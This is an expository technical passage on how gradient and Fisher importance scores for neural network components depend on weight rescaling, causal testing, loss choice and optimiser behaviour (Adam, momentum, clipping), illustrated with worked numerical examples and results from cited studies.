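Attention heads allow a wider range of changes. A head's query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ determine which tokens it draws information from. Its value matrix $W_V$ extracts that information, and its output matrix $W_O$ adds it to the running representation. The head's output depends on these matrices only through the products $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and $W_V W_O$. For any invertible matrix $G$, we can therefore replace $W_V$ by $W_V G$ and $W_O$ by $G^{-1} W_O$ without changing the function. If $G$ is a multiple of the identity,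 this only rescales the two matrices. Other choices of $G$ can mix the head's internal coordinates, making each new coordinate a combination of old ones.

For example, a head might have two internal coordinates, an input of 1, and an output $s$ that goes into the logistic function. If its value weights are 2 and 0 and its output weights are 1 and 0, then $s = 2 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 2$.

| | Original | Rescaled by 10 | Rotated by 45° |
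|---|---|---|---|
| Value weights | 2, 0 | 20, 0 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Output weights | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Output $s$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diagonal Fisher of the value weights | 0.105, 0 | 0.00105, 0 | 0.052, 0.052 |
| Diagonal Fisher of the output weights | 0.42, 0 | 42, 0 | 0.21, 0.21 |
| Removal scores of the value weights | 0.21, 0 | 0.21, 0 | 0.052, 0.052 |
| Half the Fisher of the head's multiplier | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

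Rescaling changes the diagonal Fisher but not the removal scores, while rotation changes both. In the original version, one coordinate contributes all of $s$ and the other contributes nothing. After the rotation they contribute equally, so deleting either reduces $s$ from 2 to 1. The removal scores should therefore change, but their sum also drops, from 0.21 to 0.105, so adding them doesn't give a stable score for the head. The multiplier does give a stable score, because it acts on the head's output, which is the same in all three versions.

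The full Fisher matrix shows what the diagonal loses. Write the old weights as $\theta = M\theta'$ for an invertible matrix $M$. Then the gradient becomes $g' = M^{\top} g$, and hence

$$F' = M^{\top} F\, M.$$

A change $d'$ in the new weights corresponds to the change $d = M d'$ in the old ones, so

$$d'^{\top} F'\, d' = d^{\top} F\, d.$$

The full Fisher matrix predicts the same shift in the output for a given change in the function, whichever weights we use to describe it, but the diagonal alone may not. Let $M$ be the matrix that converts changes in the new weights into changes in the old ones. If $M$ is diagonal, each score is multiplied by $M_{ii}^2$, and we can undo this if we know the factors. If $M$ mixes coordinates, the new diagonal also depends on off-diagonal entries of the old matrix, which the diagonal approximation leaves out.

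### How much do rankings change in trained models?

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling can put attention heads in any order at all. Let $a$ and $b$ be the squared gradient norms of a head's two paired matrices, where a gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives. Scaling the matrices by $1/c$ and $c$ turns the sum of the two into

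$$S^2 = a\,c^2 + \frac{b}{c^2}.$$

This can't fall below $2\sqrt{ab}$, but it has no upper limit. For example, a head with $a = b = 1$ starts at 2, and one with $a = b = 4$ starts at 8. Choosing $c = 3$ for the first head raises its score to 9.1, above the second head's. Since every head can have its own $c$, any ranking is possible. The same is true of summed diagonal Fisher scores, which change by the same factors.

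However, most of Kim's experiments don't use Fisher scores. The raw head score is the norm of the gradient over a set of examples, so it squares the averaged gradient, and gradients with opposite signs cancel. The measured overlaps therefore apply to gradient norms, although the algebra also applies to Fisher scores.

In the main experiment, Kim rescaled the heads of one layer at a time in seven language classifiers, by factors from 0.125 to 10. No predictions changed in any of the 66 tests, but the median overlap between the three highest-scoring heads before and after rescaling was only a third. Two random choices of three from the 12 heads in a layer would overlap by a quarter on average, so this strong rescaling left little of the original choice.

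The next table comes from a larger set of tests on the same models, with random subsets of the examples and two strengths of rescaling. Mild rescaling uses factors between 0.5 and 2, and strong rescaling again uses factors between 0.125 and 10. SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and MRPC are standard language tasks.

| Model and task | Top-three overlap, mild | Rank correlation, mild | Top-three overlap, strong | Rank correlation, strong |
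|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.787 | 0.844 | 0.512 | 0.550 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.701 | 0.822 | 0.424 | 0.478 |
| ELECTRA, SST-2 | 0.736 | 0.851 | 0.444 | 0.488 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.625 | 0.677 | 0.444 | 0.366 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.556 | 0.601 | 0.375 | 0.323 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.597 | 0.664 | 0.431 | 0.354 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 0.583 | 0.617 | 0.361 | 0.309 |

The same problem appears outside classifiers and attention. In the text-generating models GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large, the median top-three overlap under strong rescaling was again one in three. TinyLlama's MLP contains pairs of matrices that allow the same rescaling for each of 5,632 channels, and the 128 highest-scoring channels overlapped by 34% to 42%. Kim also rescaled each internal coordinate of six trained LoRA adapters. The top 12 then overlapped by a median of 42% for the adapters trained on SST-2 and 33% for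 those trained on MRPC.

A changed ranking can lead to a very different pruned model. Kim used raw gradient norms to remove the 22 lowest-scoring of ELECTRA's 144 heads, once with the original weights and once with a strongly rescaled version. 18 of the 22 removed heads were the same in both cases. Accuracy fell from 95.18% to 50.92%, about the level of guessing, with the original weights, but only to 94.84% with the rescaled ones. The rescaling was arbitrary and happened to help in this case. Even mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 percentage points for RoBERTa on MRPC, but on SST-2 the gaps stayed below one point even though the choice of heads changed.

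Kim found that scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to equalise the norms of paired matrices in eight public models. A factor of 0.837 changes a squared gradient by at most about 43%, whereas a factor of 2 changes it fourfold. The mild range goes well beyond the variation already present in public models, although Kim describes it as covering that variation. The experiments show that a raw ranking can't be a property of the function alone, but not that rankings from untouched models are usually wrong.

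Comparing scores is riskier when the weights have already been processed. Some quantisation methods shift scale from one matrix to the next to make the numbers easier to round. This step leaves the model's function unchanged, but scores computed before and after it can give different rankings.

### Repairs, including normalisation by the Fisher

Kim tested several ways to remove the effect of scale. One balances each pair of matrices to equal norms before computing gradients. Another multiplies a matrix's gradient norm by its weight norm, so that the scaling factors cancel as they do in the removal score. A third removes each head and measures how much the outputs change, without using gradients. In all 66 tests, each of these methods picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling.

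Even if equivalent versions of a model lead to the same pruning choices, those choices aren't necessarily good. Kim pruned RoBERTa on MRPC in four rounds, removing the lowest-scoring heads each time. With balancing, both sets of weights led to the same pruned model, which had 88.24% accuracy. Without balancing, the two runs differed on most of the heads, but both had slightly higher accuracy, at 89.22% and 89.95%.

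Fisher information enters in a further repair, which divides by it. For a head $h$, Kim computes

$$I_h = \left( \sum_{i \in h} \frac{\bar g_i^{\,2}}{\hat F_{ii} + \lambda} \right)^{1/2},$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the average gradient of the loss, $\hat F_{ii}$ is the empirical Fisher and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rescaling changes the numerator and $\hat F_{ii}$ by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same as long as $\lambda$ is negligible. The test used the value and output matrices in the last layer of RoBERTa, with the Fisher estimated from 64 examples. The raw gradient norm gave a negative rank correlation between the two versions of the model, and only one of the top three heads agreed. After normalisation, the correlation was 0.965 and all three agreed. This is a large improvement, but it comes from one layer of one model.

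The normalised score also measures something different from the Fisher. With $\lambda = 0$ and the same examples in the numerator and denominator, each term is the square of a gradient's mean divided by its mean square. In the batching example, the parameter with gradients of +3 and −3 has the higher empirical Fisher, but its normalised term is 0, while the other parameter's is 1. Normalising therefore favours parameters whose gradient has the same sign on most examples. A parameter can score zero even if the output is very sensitive to it, because its gradients on different examples can cancel.

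Adam also divides by a squared-gradient average, but its steps can still differ between equivalent versions of a model. Kim tested AdamW on the same pair of matrices, accumulating both running averages over 512 training examples without changing any weights. Applying the scaling rule to the original model's averages gave the rescaled model's averages, with relative errors below one in a million. But one AdamW step changed the product of the two matrices differently in the two versions. The cosine similarity between the changes was 0.676, and the change in the rescaled model was 3.5 times as large.

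The reason is that Adam makes the step almost independent of the size of the gradient but takes no account of the size of the weight. Suppose $W_V$ is multiplied by $c$ and $W_O$ is divided by $c$. Adam adds nearly the same $\Delta W_V$ and $\Delta W_O$ as before, so to first order the product changes by

$$\frac{1}{c}\, \Delta W_V\, W_O + c\, W_V\, \Delta W_O.$$

With plain gradient descent, the steps also change, and the factors become $1/c^2$ and $c^2$. Adam reduces the dependence on scale but doesn't remove it. Balancing the matrices first brought the AdamW change close to the original model's, with a cosine similarity of 0.995.

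### Scoring directions instead of weights

Most of these repairs deal with scale. Mixing is harder to correct because a rule applied to each coordinate separately can't undo it. Kim proves that we can mix an adapter's internal coordinates without changing the complete adapter, yet make the deletion of one coordinate change the adapter's product by an arbitrarily large amount. The paper also gives a score that mixing can't change, but it applies to the product of a pair of matrices as a whole and doesn't rank the parts.

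We can avoid relying on the given coordinates by ranking the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix $F$ by their eigenvalues, which measure curvature. If we rotate the weights, the new Fisher matrix $F'$ has the same eigenvalues as $F$, and its eigenvectors rotate with the weights, so each eigenvector still represents the same change in the function.

A single weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a Fisher matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, too many to use in full. If the weight matrix receives an input $x$ and the gradient at its output is $\delta$, the gradient of the weights is $\delta x^{\top}$. K-FAC, a common approximation developed by Martens and Grosse in 2015, treats $\delta$ and $x$ as independent, so it needs only the averages of $\delta \delta^{\top}$ and $x x^{\top}$, which have a million entries each. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of the first average with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$,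 and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of the second with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then the direction $u_i v_j^{\top}$ in weight space has curvature $\lambda_i \mu_j$ under this approximation.

In 2025, Merullo and colleagues applied this idea to memorisation in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They decomposed weight matrices into such directions, ordered them by curvature and removed those with low curvature. The edited language models recited much less memorised text. They kept their general logical reasoning ability but got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source to consult.

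Memorised text can depend on directions with low curvature, even though the model's loss on such a text is very sensitive to small changes in the weights, because the curvature is an average over many texts. Suppose one direction has a squared gradient of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while another has a squared gradient of 100 on one text and 0 on the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so a mechanism that many texts share ranks above one that a single text depends on heavily. A direction with a low average can therefore be essential to a rare case, which is consistent with the damage to arithmetic and factual recall.

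Scoring directions instead of individual weights doesn't solve the problem of scale. Under $F' = M^{\top} F M$, the eigenvalues stay the same if $M$ is a rotation, but they can change if $M$ stretches the weights. Multiplying a whole matrix by 10 divides all its curvatures by 100, which keeps their order within that matrix but can reverse comparisons with other matrices. Multiplying only the part of the matrix belonging to one attention head by 10 can also change the order within the matrix.

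## Does a high score show that a component carries out the behaviour?

A squared gradient can be high for a component that doesn't carry out the behaviour and zero for one that does. Suppose that one attention head scores far above the rest on prompts such as "The capital of France is". The claim that this head retrieves the capital is causal, because it implies that changing the head's output would change the answer. Researchers test such claims by changing the output and measuring the effect, whereas a squared gradient comes from an unmodified run.

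### What a causal test involves

The simplest test is to ablate the head by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and check whether the model still answers "Paris". If it doesn't, the model needs the head for this prompt, but it may need the head for every other prompt too.

Activation patching is more specific. A researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", records the head's output, and inserts it into the run on the prompt about France. If the answer changes to "Rome", the head carries information about the country. A head that only keeps the sentence grammatical has much the same output on both prompts, so swapping its output makes little difference.

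A gradient can estimate the result. Let $a$ be the head's output on the French prompt, $a'$ its output on the Italian one, and $m$ a number that measures the behaviour. To first order,

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)^{\top}\, \nabla_a m.$$

This estimate is called attribution patching. A squared gradient keeps the size of $\nabla_a m$ but leaves out $a' - a$, the change in the component's output between the two prompts. Suppose one component has a gradient of 2 and the same output on both prompts, while another has a gradient of 0.5 and an output that changes by 3. Their squared gradients are 4 and 0.25, but the estimated effects of replacing each component's output with its output on the other prompt are 0 and 1.5.

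### Helpful and harmful components

Squaring a derivative also removes its sign. In the logistic model, suppose three heads add 2, −2 and 1 to $s$, the number that determines the probability of the correct answer. Then $s = 1$ and the loss is 0.31 nats. The derivatives below are with respect to a multiplier on each head's output.

| Head adds to $s$ | Derivative of the loss | Squared derivative | Change in loss when the head is removed |
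|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.54 | 0.29 | +1.00 |
| −2 | +0.54 | 0.29 | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.27 | 0.07 | +0.38 |

The top two heads have the same score, but removing one of them does the most damage and removing the other improves the prediction.

Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, define a signed score for attention heads in models that answer questions about images. They put a multiplier on each head and differentiate the next-token loss with respect to that multiplier. A negative derivative marks a supportive head, because amplifying it would lower the loss, and a positive one marks a potentially harmful head. Their importance maps use the absolute value, so they don't distinguish between the two groups.

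"Supportive" here means supportive of the chosen token, which may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an image shows a speech addressed to Brezhnev, but the model answers that it is addressed to Gorbachev. If the wrong answer is the target, the heads that caused the mistake count as supportive.

Signed scores also have a weakness, because derivatives of opposite sign can cancel when averaged, as in the batching example. A head that affects every answer may therefore have an average derivative of zero. It makes sense to record both the average derivative and the average squared derivative, since both come from the same backward passes.

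### Components that every task needs

Some components are necessary for producing any text, so they score high on any dataset. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) ranked the MLP neurons of MedGemma, a medical language model, by their activation times the size of their outgoing weights. About 88 of the top 100 neurons for medical questions were also in the top 100 for non-clinical questions, which included mathematics, computer science and common sense. This ranking uses no gradients, but gradients probably have the same problem. The gradient with respect to a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, so a neuron that is strongly active on every dataset tends to get high squared gradients on every dataset.

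Attribution patching should be less affected, because it compares two inputs. Even so, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports large overlaps between unrelated tasks. The study applied the method to the connections between components, called edges, and kept the 400 with the highest scores. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Yelp reviews, the top edges for judging the sentiment of those reviews overlapped by 16.75% with those for judging film reviews, but by 44.5% with those for answering questions about Wikipedia passages. In GPT-2 Small, the top edges for Yelp reviews overlapped by 45.25% with those for film reviews and by 41% to 43% with those for translating English to French.

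Part of the reason may be how Li and colleagues corrupted their inputs. They replaced the informative words with a mask symbol, and some components may respond to the odd symbol rather than to the missing information. Using a different placeholder gave edge rankings that correlated with the original rankings at only about 0.7.

To find task-specific components, a researcher also needs scores from a control dataset, whose prompts have a similar length and format but don't call for the behaviour. If one component scores 10 on both datasets and another scores 2 on the task and 0.1 on the control, the second is the better candidate, even though its task score is lower. The model should also be about equally confident on both datasets, because uncertainty alone can raise scores throughout the network.

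### Zero scores for components that do the work

A component can also be essential and score zero. Let two units have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, both equal to 1, and let the model's logit (the number it converts into a probability) be

$$s = 6 \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2).$$

The sum is 2, well above the limit of 1, so a small change in either unit has no effect and both gradients are zero. The Fisher information of the weights feeding the units is zero as well.

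| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Removing either unit changes nothing because the other is enough, but removing both reduces the model to guessing. Ablating one component at a time therefore misses these units, as the gradient does, and only ablating them together shows what they do.

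Averaging the gradient along a path can also help, which is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. If both activations rise together from 0 to 1, each unit's gradient is 6 until they reach 0.5 and 0 after that. The average is 3 per unit, which adds up to the full logit of 6. The result depends on the path. If $h_1$ rises alone while $h_2$ stays at 1, the gradient for $h_1$ is zero all the way.

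Real networks contain backups of this kind. When a researcher ablates a component, others may compensate. This compensation, called self-repair, makes the ablated component look less important than it was.

Interactions can reverse the direction of an effect. Lu and colleagues amplified two groups of heads, chosen by how much each head attended to the image. On a set of visual mathematics problems, the unmodified R1-Onevision model scored 33.5%. Amplifying only the image-focused heads gave 33.9%, and amplifying only the text-focused heads gave 29.6%. If these effects were additive, amplifying both groups would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points, but it raised accuracy to 39.1%.

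### The choice of loss

To compute a gradient, a researcher has to turn the behaviour into a number, and the choice of number can change how components rank. Suppose the possible next words are "Paris", "Rome" and "the", with logits of 3, 2 and 3. Component A adds 2 to the logits of both cities, so it makes a city name more likely. Component B adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" only.

| | Log-probability of "Paris" | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" |
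|---|---|---|
| Squared derivative, component A | 0.71 | 0 |
| Squared derivative, component B | 0.33 | 1 |

The log-probability of "Paris" ranks A first, because A lowers the probability of "the", which raises the probability of "Paris". The difference between the two cities' logits gives A no weight and ranks B first, because B distinguishes the cities. Both measures are valid, but only the difference suits the claim that a component encodes which city is the capital.

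The true Fisher doesn't single out any answer, so it also counts how sensitive the choice between "Paris" and "the" is to the component. For longer behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request, the log-probability of one particular refusal also depends on its wording, so a component that controls politeness may score high.

### Do the parts that changed most explain what a model learned?

Researchers sometimes look for the source of a new ability in the parts of the model that changed most during training. Li and colleagues tested this idea in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned all the weights on sentiment classification, question answering or translation, using two datasets for each task. For every layer, they measured the change in attention patterns as the KL divergence between the old and new attention weights. They compared this change with the layer's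 causal importance, the sum of its scores among the top 400 edges.

The layers whose attention changed most were often not the layers with the highest importance. Importance was also concentrated in fewer layers than the change in attention. It scored between 0.40 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (evenly spread), and the change in attention scored higher. Showing a mismatch still requires comparing the two profiles layer by layer, because a narrow peak and a broad one can have the same centre. A layer's attention can also change because earlier layers send it different inputs, even if its own weights have hardly moved.

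To test whether the top edges mattered, Li and colleagues replaced those edges' contributions with ones from corrupted inputs. Performance fell by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The drop for random edges is surprisingly large, because GPT-2 Small has more than 30,000 edges and a random 400 would include only about five of the top 400. In a separate test, setting every edge outside the top 400 to zero preserved about 90% of performance on Yelp. Corruption may do more damage than zeroing because corrupted activations pass false information to later layers, whereas zeros only remove information.

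*Beyond Endpoint Gains* compares two medical models, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, with the general models they came from. On 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions, the medical models scored 8.5 and 4.5 percentage points higher, respectively. The study then added parts of the weight change to each general model and measured how much of the gain they reproduced. For randomly selected parts, it averaged the results over ten draws.

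| Part of the weight change added | Share of gain, MedGemma | Share of gain, HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| All attention and MLP matrices | 97% | 118% |
| MLP matrices only | 70% | 102% |
| Attention matrices only | 36% | 34% |
| Random selection with as many parameters as the MLP | 81% | 112% |
| Random selection with as much squared change as the MLP | 56% | 110% |

In MedGemma, the attention matrices hold 17% of the parameters but account for 35% of the squared change, and by themselves they reproduce about a third of the gain. The MLP matrices reproduce more, but they are also much larger. Random selections of the same size did at least as well, so the paper concludes that the gain can't be attributed to the MLP alone.

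The comparison by size is less damaging to the MLP than it looks. A random selection with 83% of the parameters can take at most 17% from attention, so it must include at least 80% of the MLP's parameters. What the comparison shows is that swapping some of the MLP changes for attention changes helps, so both kinds of matrix contribute. (One result for HuatuoGPT-o1 is also in doubt. Undoing the attention changes should give the same model as adding only the MLP changes, but the paper reports 76% of the gain for one and 102% for the other.)

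HuatuoGPT-o1 also shows redundancy, where a component can produce much of an effect without being necessary for it. The change to the matrices that carry the MLP's output reproduced 51% of the gain by itself, but the other changes reproduced 116% without it. When the study left out each of the seven kinds of matrix in turn, the rest always reproduced at least 108%. These figures are imprecise because the whole gain is only about 82 questions, but the pattern resembles the example of the two units that can stand in for each other.

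### A case where gradients found the right neuron

Gradients and weight changes do locate a behaviour correctly when training forces it to depend on a single neuron. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. With ordinary training, the reports closely matched the true values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activation with a different value, the reports often did not match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to infer the activation from other information correlated with it.

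Tang and colleagues then changed the training by overwriting the neuron with random values, which the model couldn't infer from the text, and training the model to report them. In the resulting versions of Llama-3.2-1B, they compared how much each neuron's weights had changed within the target's layer. The target always ranked first in two of the three matrices that define a neuron, though not in the third, which sets the activation being reported.

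For two of these models, Tang and colleagues also computed the gradient times the activation, which is the derivative with respect to a multiplier on the neuron. It was highest at the correct neuron and layer. They did not treat this as proof, writing that "Correct attribution does not suggest causality". They injected values into other neurons and found no correlation with the reports, which confirmed that the model was reading the target neuron.

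This was an easy test for a gradient because the researchers knew the answer in advance, the behaviour was a single number, and the training discouraged the model from using other sources. The score was also signed and included the activation, so the result doesn't directly validate squared gradients.

### Does finding a component show where to edit?

Even a real intervention may not show which weights to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a factual prompt and then restores the original activations at one layer to see whether the correct answer returns. They also edited the same facts at different layers of GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. Some layers were much better for editing than others, but the tracing results for a fact barely predicted where editing it would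 work.

The two findings are compatible because an edit only has to override the old answer somewhere between the subject and the output. It can do this without changing the components that originally retrieved the fact.

Later work suggests that localisation matters more when the goal is more demanding. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that edits to the components that look up a fact were more robust when the question took a different form, and harder to reverse by further training. Li and colleagues used localisation to decide which components to protect. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on an unrelated one, and the harm tended to be greater when the tasks shared more of their top edges. Freezing the shared components recovered part of the lost performance. However, freezing any large part of a model can limit forgetting, so the fair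 comparison is with freezing an equal number of random components.

### Gradients as a first filter

The main argument for gradient scores is that they need little computation. MedGemma has 348,160 MLP neurons, and ablating them one at a time takes that many runs for each prompt. Testing every pair would take about 60 billion. One forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for every neuron, so a researcher can use gradients to choose a few hundred candidates and then ablate or patch those. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, similarly lists gradient methods among the ways of locating components and treats intervention on them as a separate stage.

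Intervening on the selected components can rule out false candidates, but it can't find components that the filter missed. One way to check for those is to ablate a random sample of the rejected components. If none of 100 has a large effect when removed alone, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the rejected components would.

That check still misses duplicates, such as the two units in the earlier example. A test that can find them keeps only the selected components and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a control prompt. If the behaviour disappears, the filter excluded something that matters. If the behaviour remains, the selected components are enough to produce it on those prompts. A random selection of the same size should also be tested, in case many selections would be enough.

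## Why can a parameter with a high score barely change in training?

A squared-gradient score is also a poor guide to a parameter's net change in training, the difference between its final and initial values. Squaring removes the gradients' signs, the optimiser rescales the gradients, and rounding may erase the resulting update.

### Plain gradient descent

Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate $\alpha$ times the gradient at every step. After $T$ steps, a parameter has changed by

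$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t = -\alpha\, T\, \bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the run, with its sign. So the net change follows the first moment, while the score is the second. The two are related, because a variance can't be negative and the squared average is therefore never larger than the average square:

$$|\theta_T - \theta_0| \le \alpha\, T \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}\textstyle\sum_t g_t^2}.$$

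A low score therefore limits how far a parameter can move. With 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.00001, a parameter with an average squared gradient of 0.0001 can move by at most 0.0001. If its average squared gradient is 1, it can move by anywhere from 0 to 0.01, depending on how much its gradients cancel out.

Random gradients cancel less neatly than that. If each batch gradient is an independent draw with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared net change is

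$$\alpha^2 \left( T^2 \mu^2 + T \sigma^2 \right).$$

The part of a parameter's movement due to the mean gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the part due to gradient noise grows only with the square root of that number. If a parameter's mean gradient is a hundredth of its noise, the two parts are equal after 10,000 steps. In a shorter fine-tuning run, most of this parameter's movement is a random walk. Parameters with higher scores then move more, but little of that movement comes from learning.

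The limit also requires a score computed from the gradients used in training. The true Fisher doesn't meet this requirement, because it draws its labels from the model rather than from the training data. A parameter can therefore have a low Fisher score and still move quickly when the new data contradict the model. Suppose the one-weight logistic model gives output 1 a probability of 0.98, but every label in the new data is 0. The root of the true Fisher is 0.14, while the gradient is 0.98 on every example.

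### Adam divides by the root of the score

Adam divides the running average of a parameter's gradients by the square root of the running average of its squared gradients, and this second average is itself a squared-gradient score. As an example, three parameters are trained over the same 1,000 steps with Adam's usual settings and a learning rate of 0.00001.

| Gradient | Average squared gradient | Net change, gradient descent | Net change, Adam |
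|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Always 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Alternates between +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.000018 |

With Adam, the first two parameters move equally far even though their scores differ by a factor of 10,000. The first and third have equal scores, but the first moves more than 500 times as far. The third parameter, whose gradient alternates in sign, moves almost entirely at the start of training, when Adam has few gradients to average and takes a full step of 0.00001. Later its steps shrink to about 0.0000005, and each one undoes the one before. Perfect alternation is an extreme case, but even if the signs were random, the third parameter would typically end up about 0.0003 from its starting value under either optimiser, a thirtieth of the distance covered by the first.

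Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, rewrite the ratio that Adam uses, leaving out the small constant $\epsilon$, so that this behaviour is easier to see:

$$\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\hat m)}{\sqrt{1 + (\hat v - \hat m^2)/\hat m^2}}.$$

The difference $\hat v - \hat m^2$ estimates the variance of the gradient. The sign of the first moment therefore sets the direction of Adam's step, while the learning rate and the size of the noise relative to the mean set its length. The step equals the learning rate when there is no noise, 71% of it when the noise is as large as the mean, and 10% when the noise is ten times as large. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows that when the noise is much larger than the mean, the step is proportional to the mean divided by the standard deviation. Kingma and Ba call the ratio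 $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ the signal-to-noise ratio and point out that it usually falls towards zero near an optimum, which shortens the steps there.

A higher score can even make a parameter move less under Adam, which scales each step by the ratio of the mean gradient to the root of the average squared gradient. Suppose two parameters both have a mean gradient of 0.1, but their average squared gradients are 0.02 and 1. Their ratios are 0.71 and 0.1, so over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 they move by about 0.007 and 0.001. The second parameter has 50 times the score but moves about a seventh as far. Gradient descent at the same learning rate would move both by 0.001.

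So we can't use a score computed before training to predict how much a parameter will move unless we also know the optimiser. *Do We Need Adam?* gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Plain stochastic gradient descent changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights, less than a thousandth of the number that AdamW changed, and its models performed as well as AdamW's or better.

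### The first step is the sign of the gradient

At the first step, both of Adam's running averages contain a single gradient $g$. They are $m_1 = (1-\beta_1)\,g$ and $v_1 = (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$, and the bias correction divides them by $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$. This leaves $\hat m_1 = g$ and $\hat v_1 = g^2$, so the update is

$$\theta_1 - \theta_0 = -\alpha\, \frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} \approx -\alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

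In this step, every parameter with a gradient well above $\epsilon$ moves the same distance, so a ranking by squared gradients doesn't predict how far parameters move.

The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, matters only when the gradient is about that small or smaller. A gradient of $10^{-8}$ gives half the full step, and one of $10^{-12}$ gives a ten-thousandth of it. Few parameters have gradients this small. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over a billion parameters, each entry is about 0.00003, still 3,000 times larger than $\epsilon$. Very low scores can therefore identify parameters that hardly move under Adam, but differences between ordinary scores don't affect the first step.

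### Momentum and the two memories

Momentum is the averaging in Adam's numerator, which covers roughly the last ten gradients when $\beta_1 = 0.9$. It keeps the alternating parameter's swings small. Without it, the later steps would be full-sized. The net change over many steps would be about zero either way, so momentum affects the length of the path much more than where it ends.

The denominator averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, much longer than the numerator's average, and this difference matters more. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1, jumps to 100 on one batch and then returns to 1. The average of squared gradients rises from 1 to 11. Fifty steps later, the outlier has almost no effect on the numerator, but the updates are still only about a third of the learning rate. After 700 steps they are about 40%. One unusual batch has therefore raised the parameter's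 score and made its updates smaller for hundreds of steps.

The opposite can happen to a parameter with a long history of tiny gradients. When its gradient suddenly grows, the numerator responds before the denominator, and the update can exceed the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that it is never more than

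$$\alpha \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}},$$

or ten times the learning rate at the usual settings. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which many developers of language models use, the limit is 1.41 times the learning rate. In an artificial test with 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by large constant ones, the update peaked at 6.57 times the learning rate after 12 large gradients. If the two memories are equally long, the update can't exceed the learning rate once the averages have settled.

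Slower changes have an effect too. Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, study a gradient that keeps its sign while its size changes gradually. Let $\delta$ be the relative change in its size per step, and let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the lengths of the two memories. To first order, each average lags behind the current gradient:

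$$m \approx g\,(1 - \tau_1 \delta), \qquad \sqrt{v} \approx |g|\,(1 - \tau_2 \delta), \qquad \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} \approx \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\bigl(1 + (\tau_2 - \tau_1)\,\delta\bigr).$$

At the usual settings, $\tau_2 - \tau_1$ is about 990 steps. If the gradient shrinks by only 0.01% per step, the updates are about 10% smaller than the learning rate. Adam's updates therefore depend on any trend in the gradient's size, although the size of a constant gradient has no effect on them. The correction disappears when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) shows that Adam's averages at this setting amount to running estimates of the gradient's mean and variance.

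### Clipping, weight decay and learning rates

Most training programs clip gradients. If the whole model's gradient is longer than some limit, often 1, the program scales all its entries down by the same factor. A score computed from unclipped gradients can therefore be dominated by a few extreme batches that had little influence on training. Suppose a parameter's gradient is +1 on 99 batches and −100 on one, and clipping shrinks that one batch's gradient a hundredfold. Clipping then lowers the score, which is the average square, from 101 to 1. It also changes the mean gradient from −0.01 to +0.98, so the parameter moves steadily in the opposite direction.

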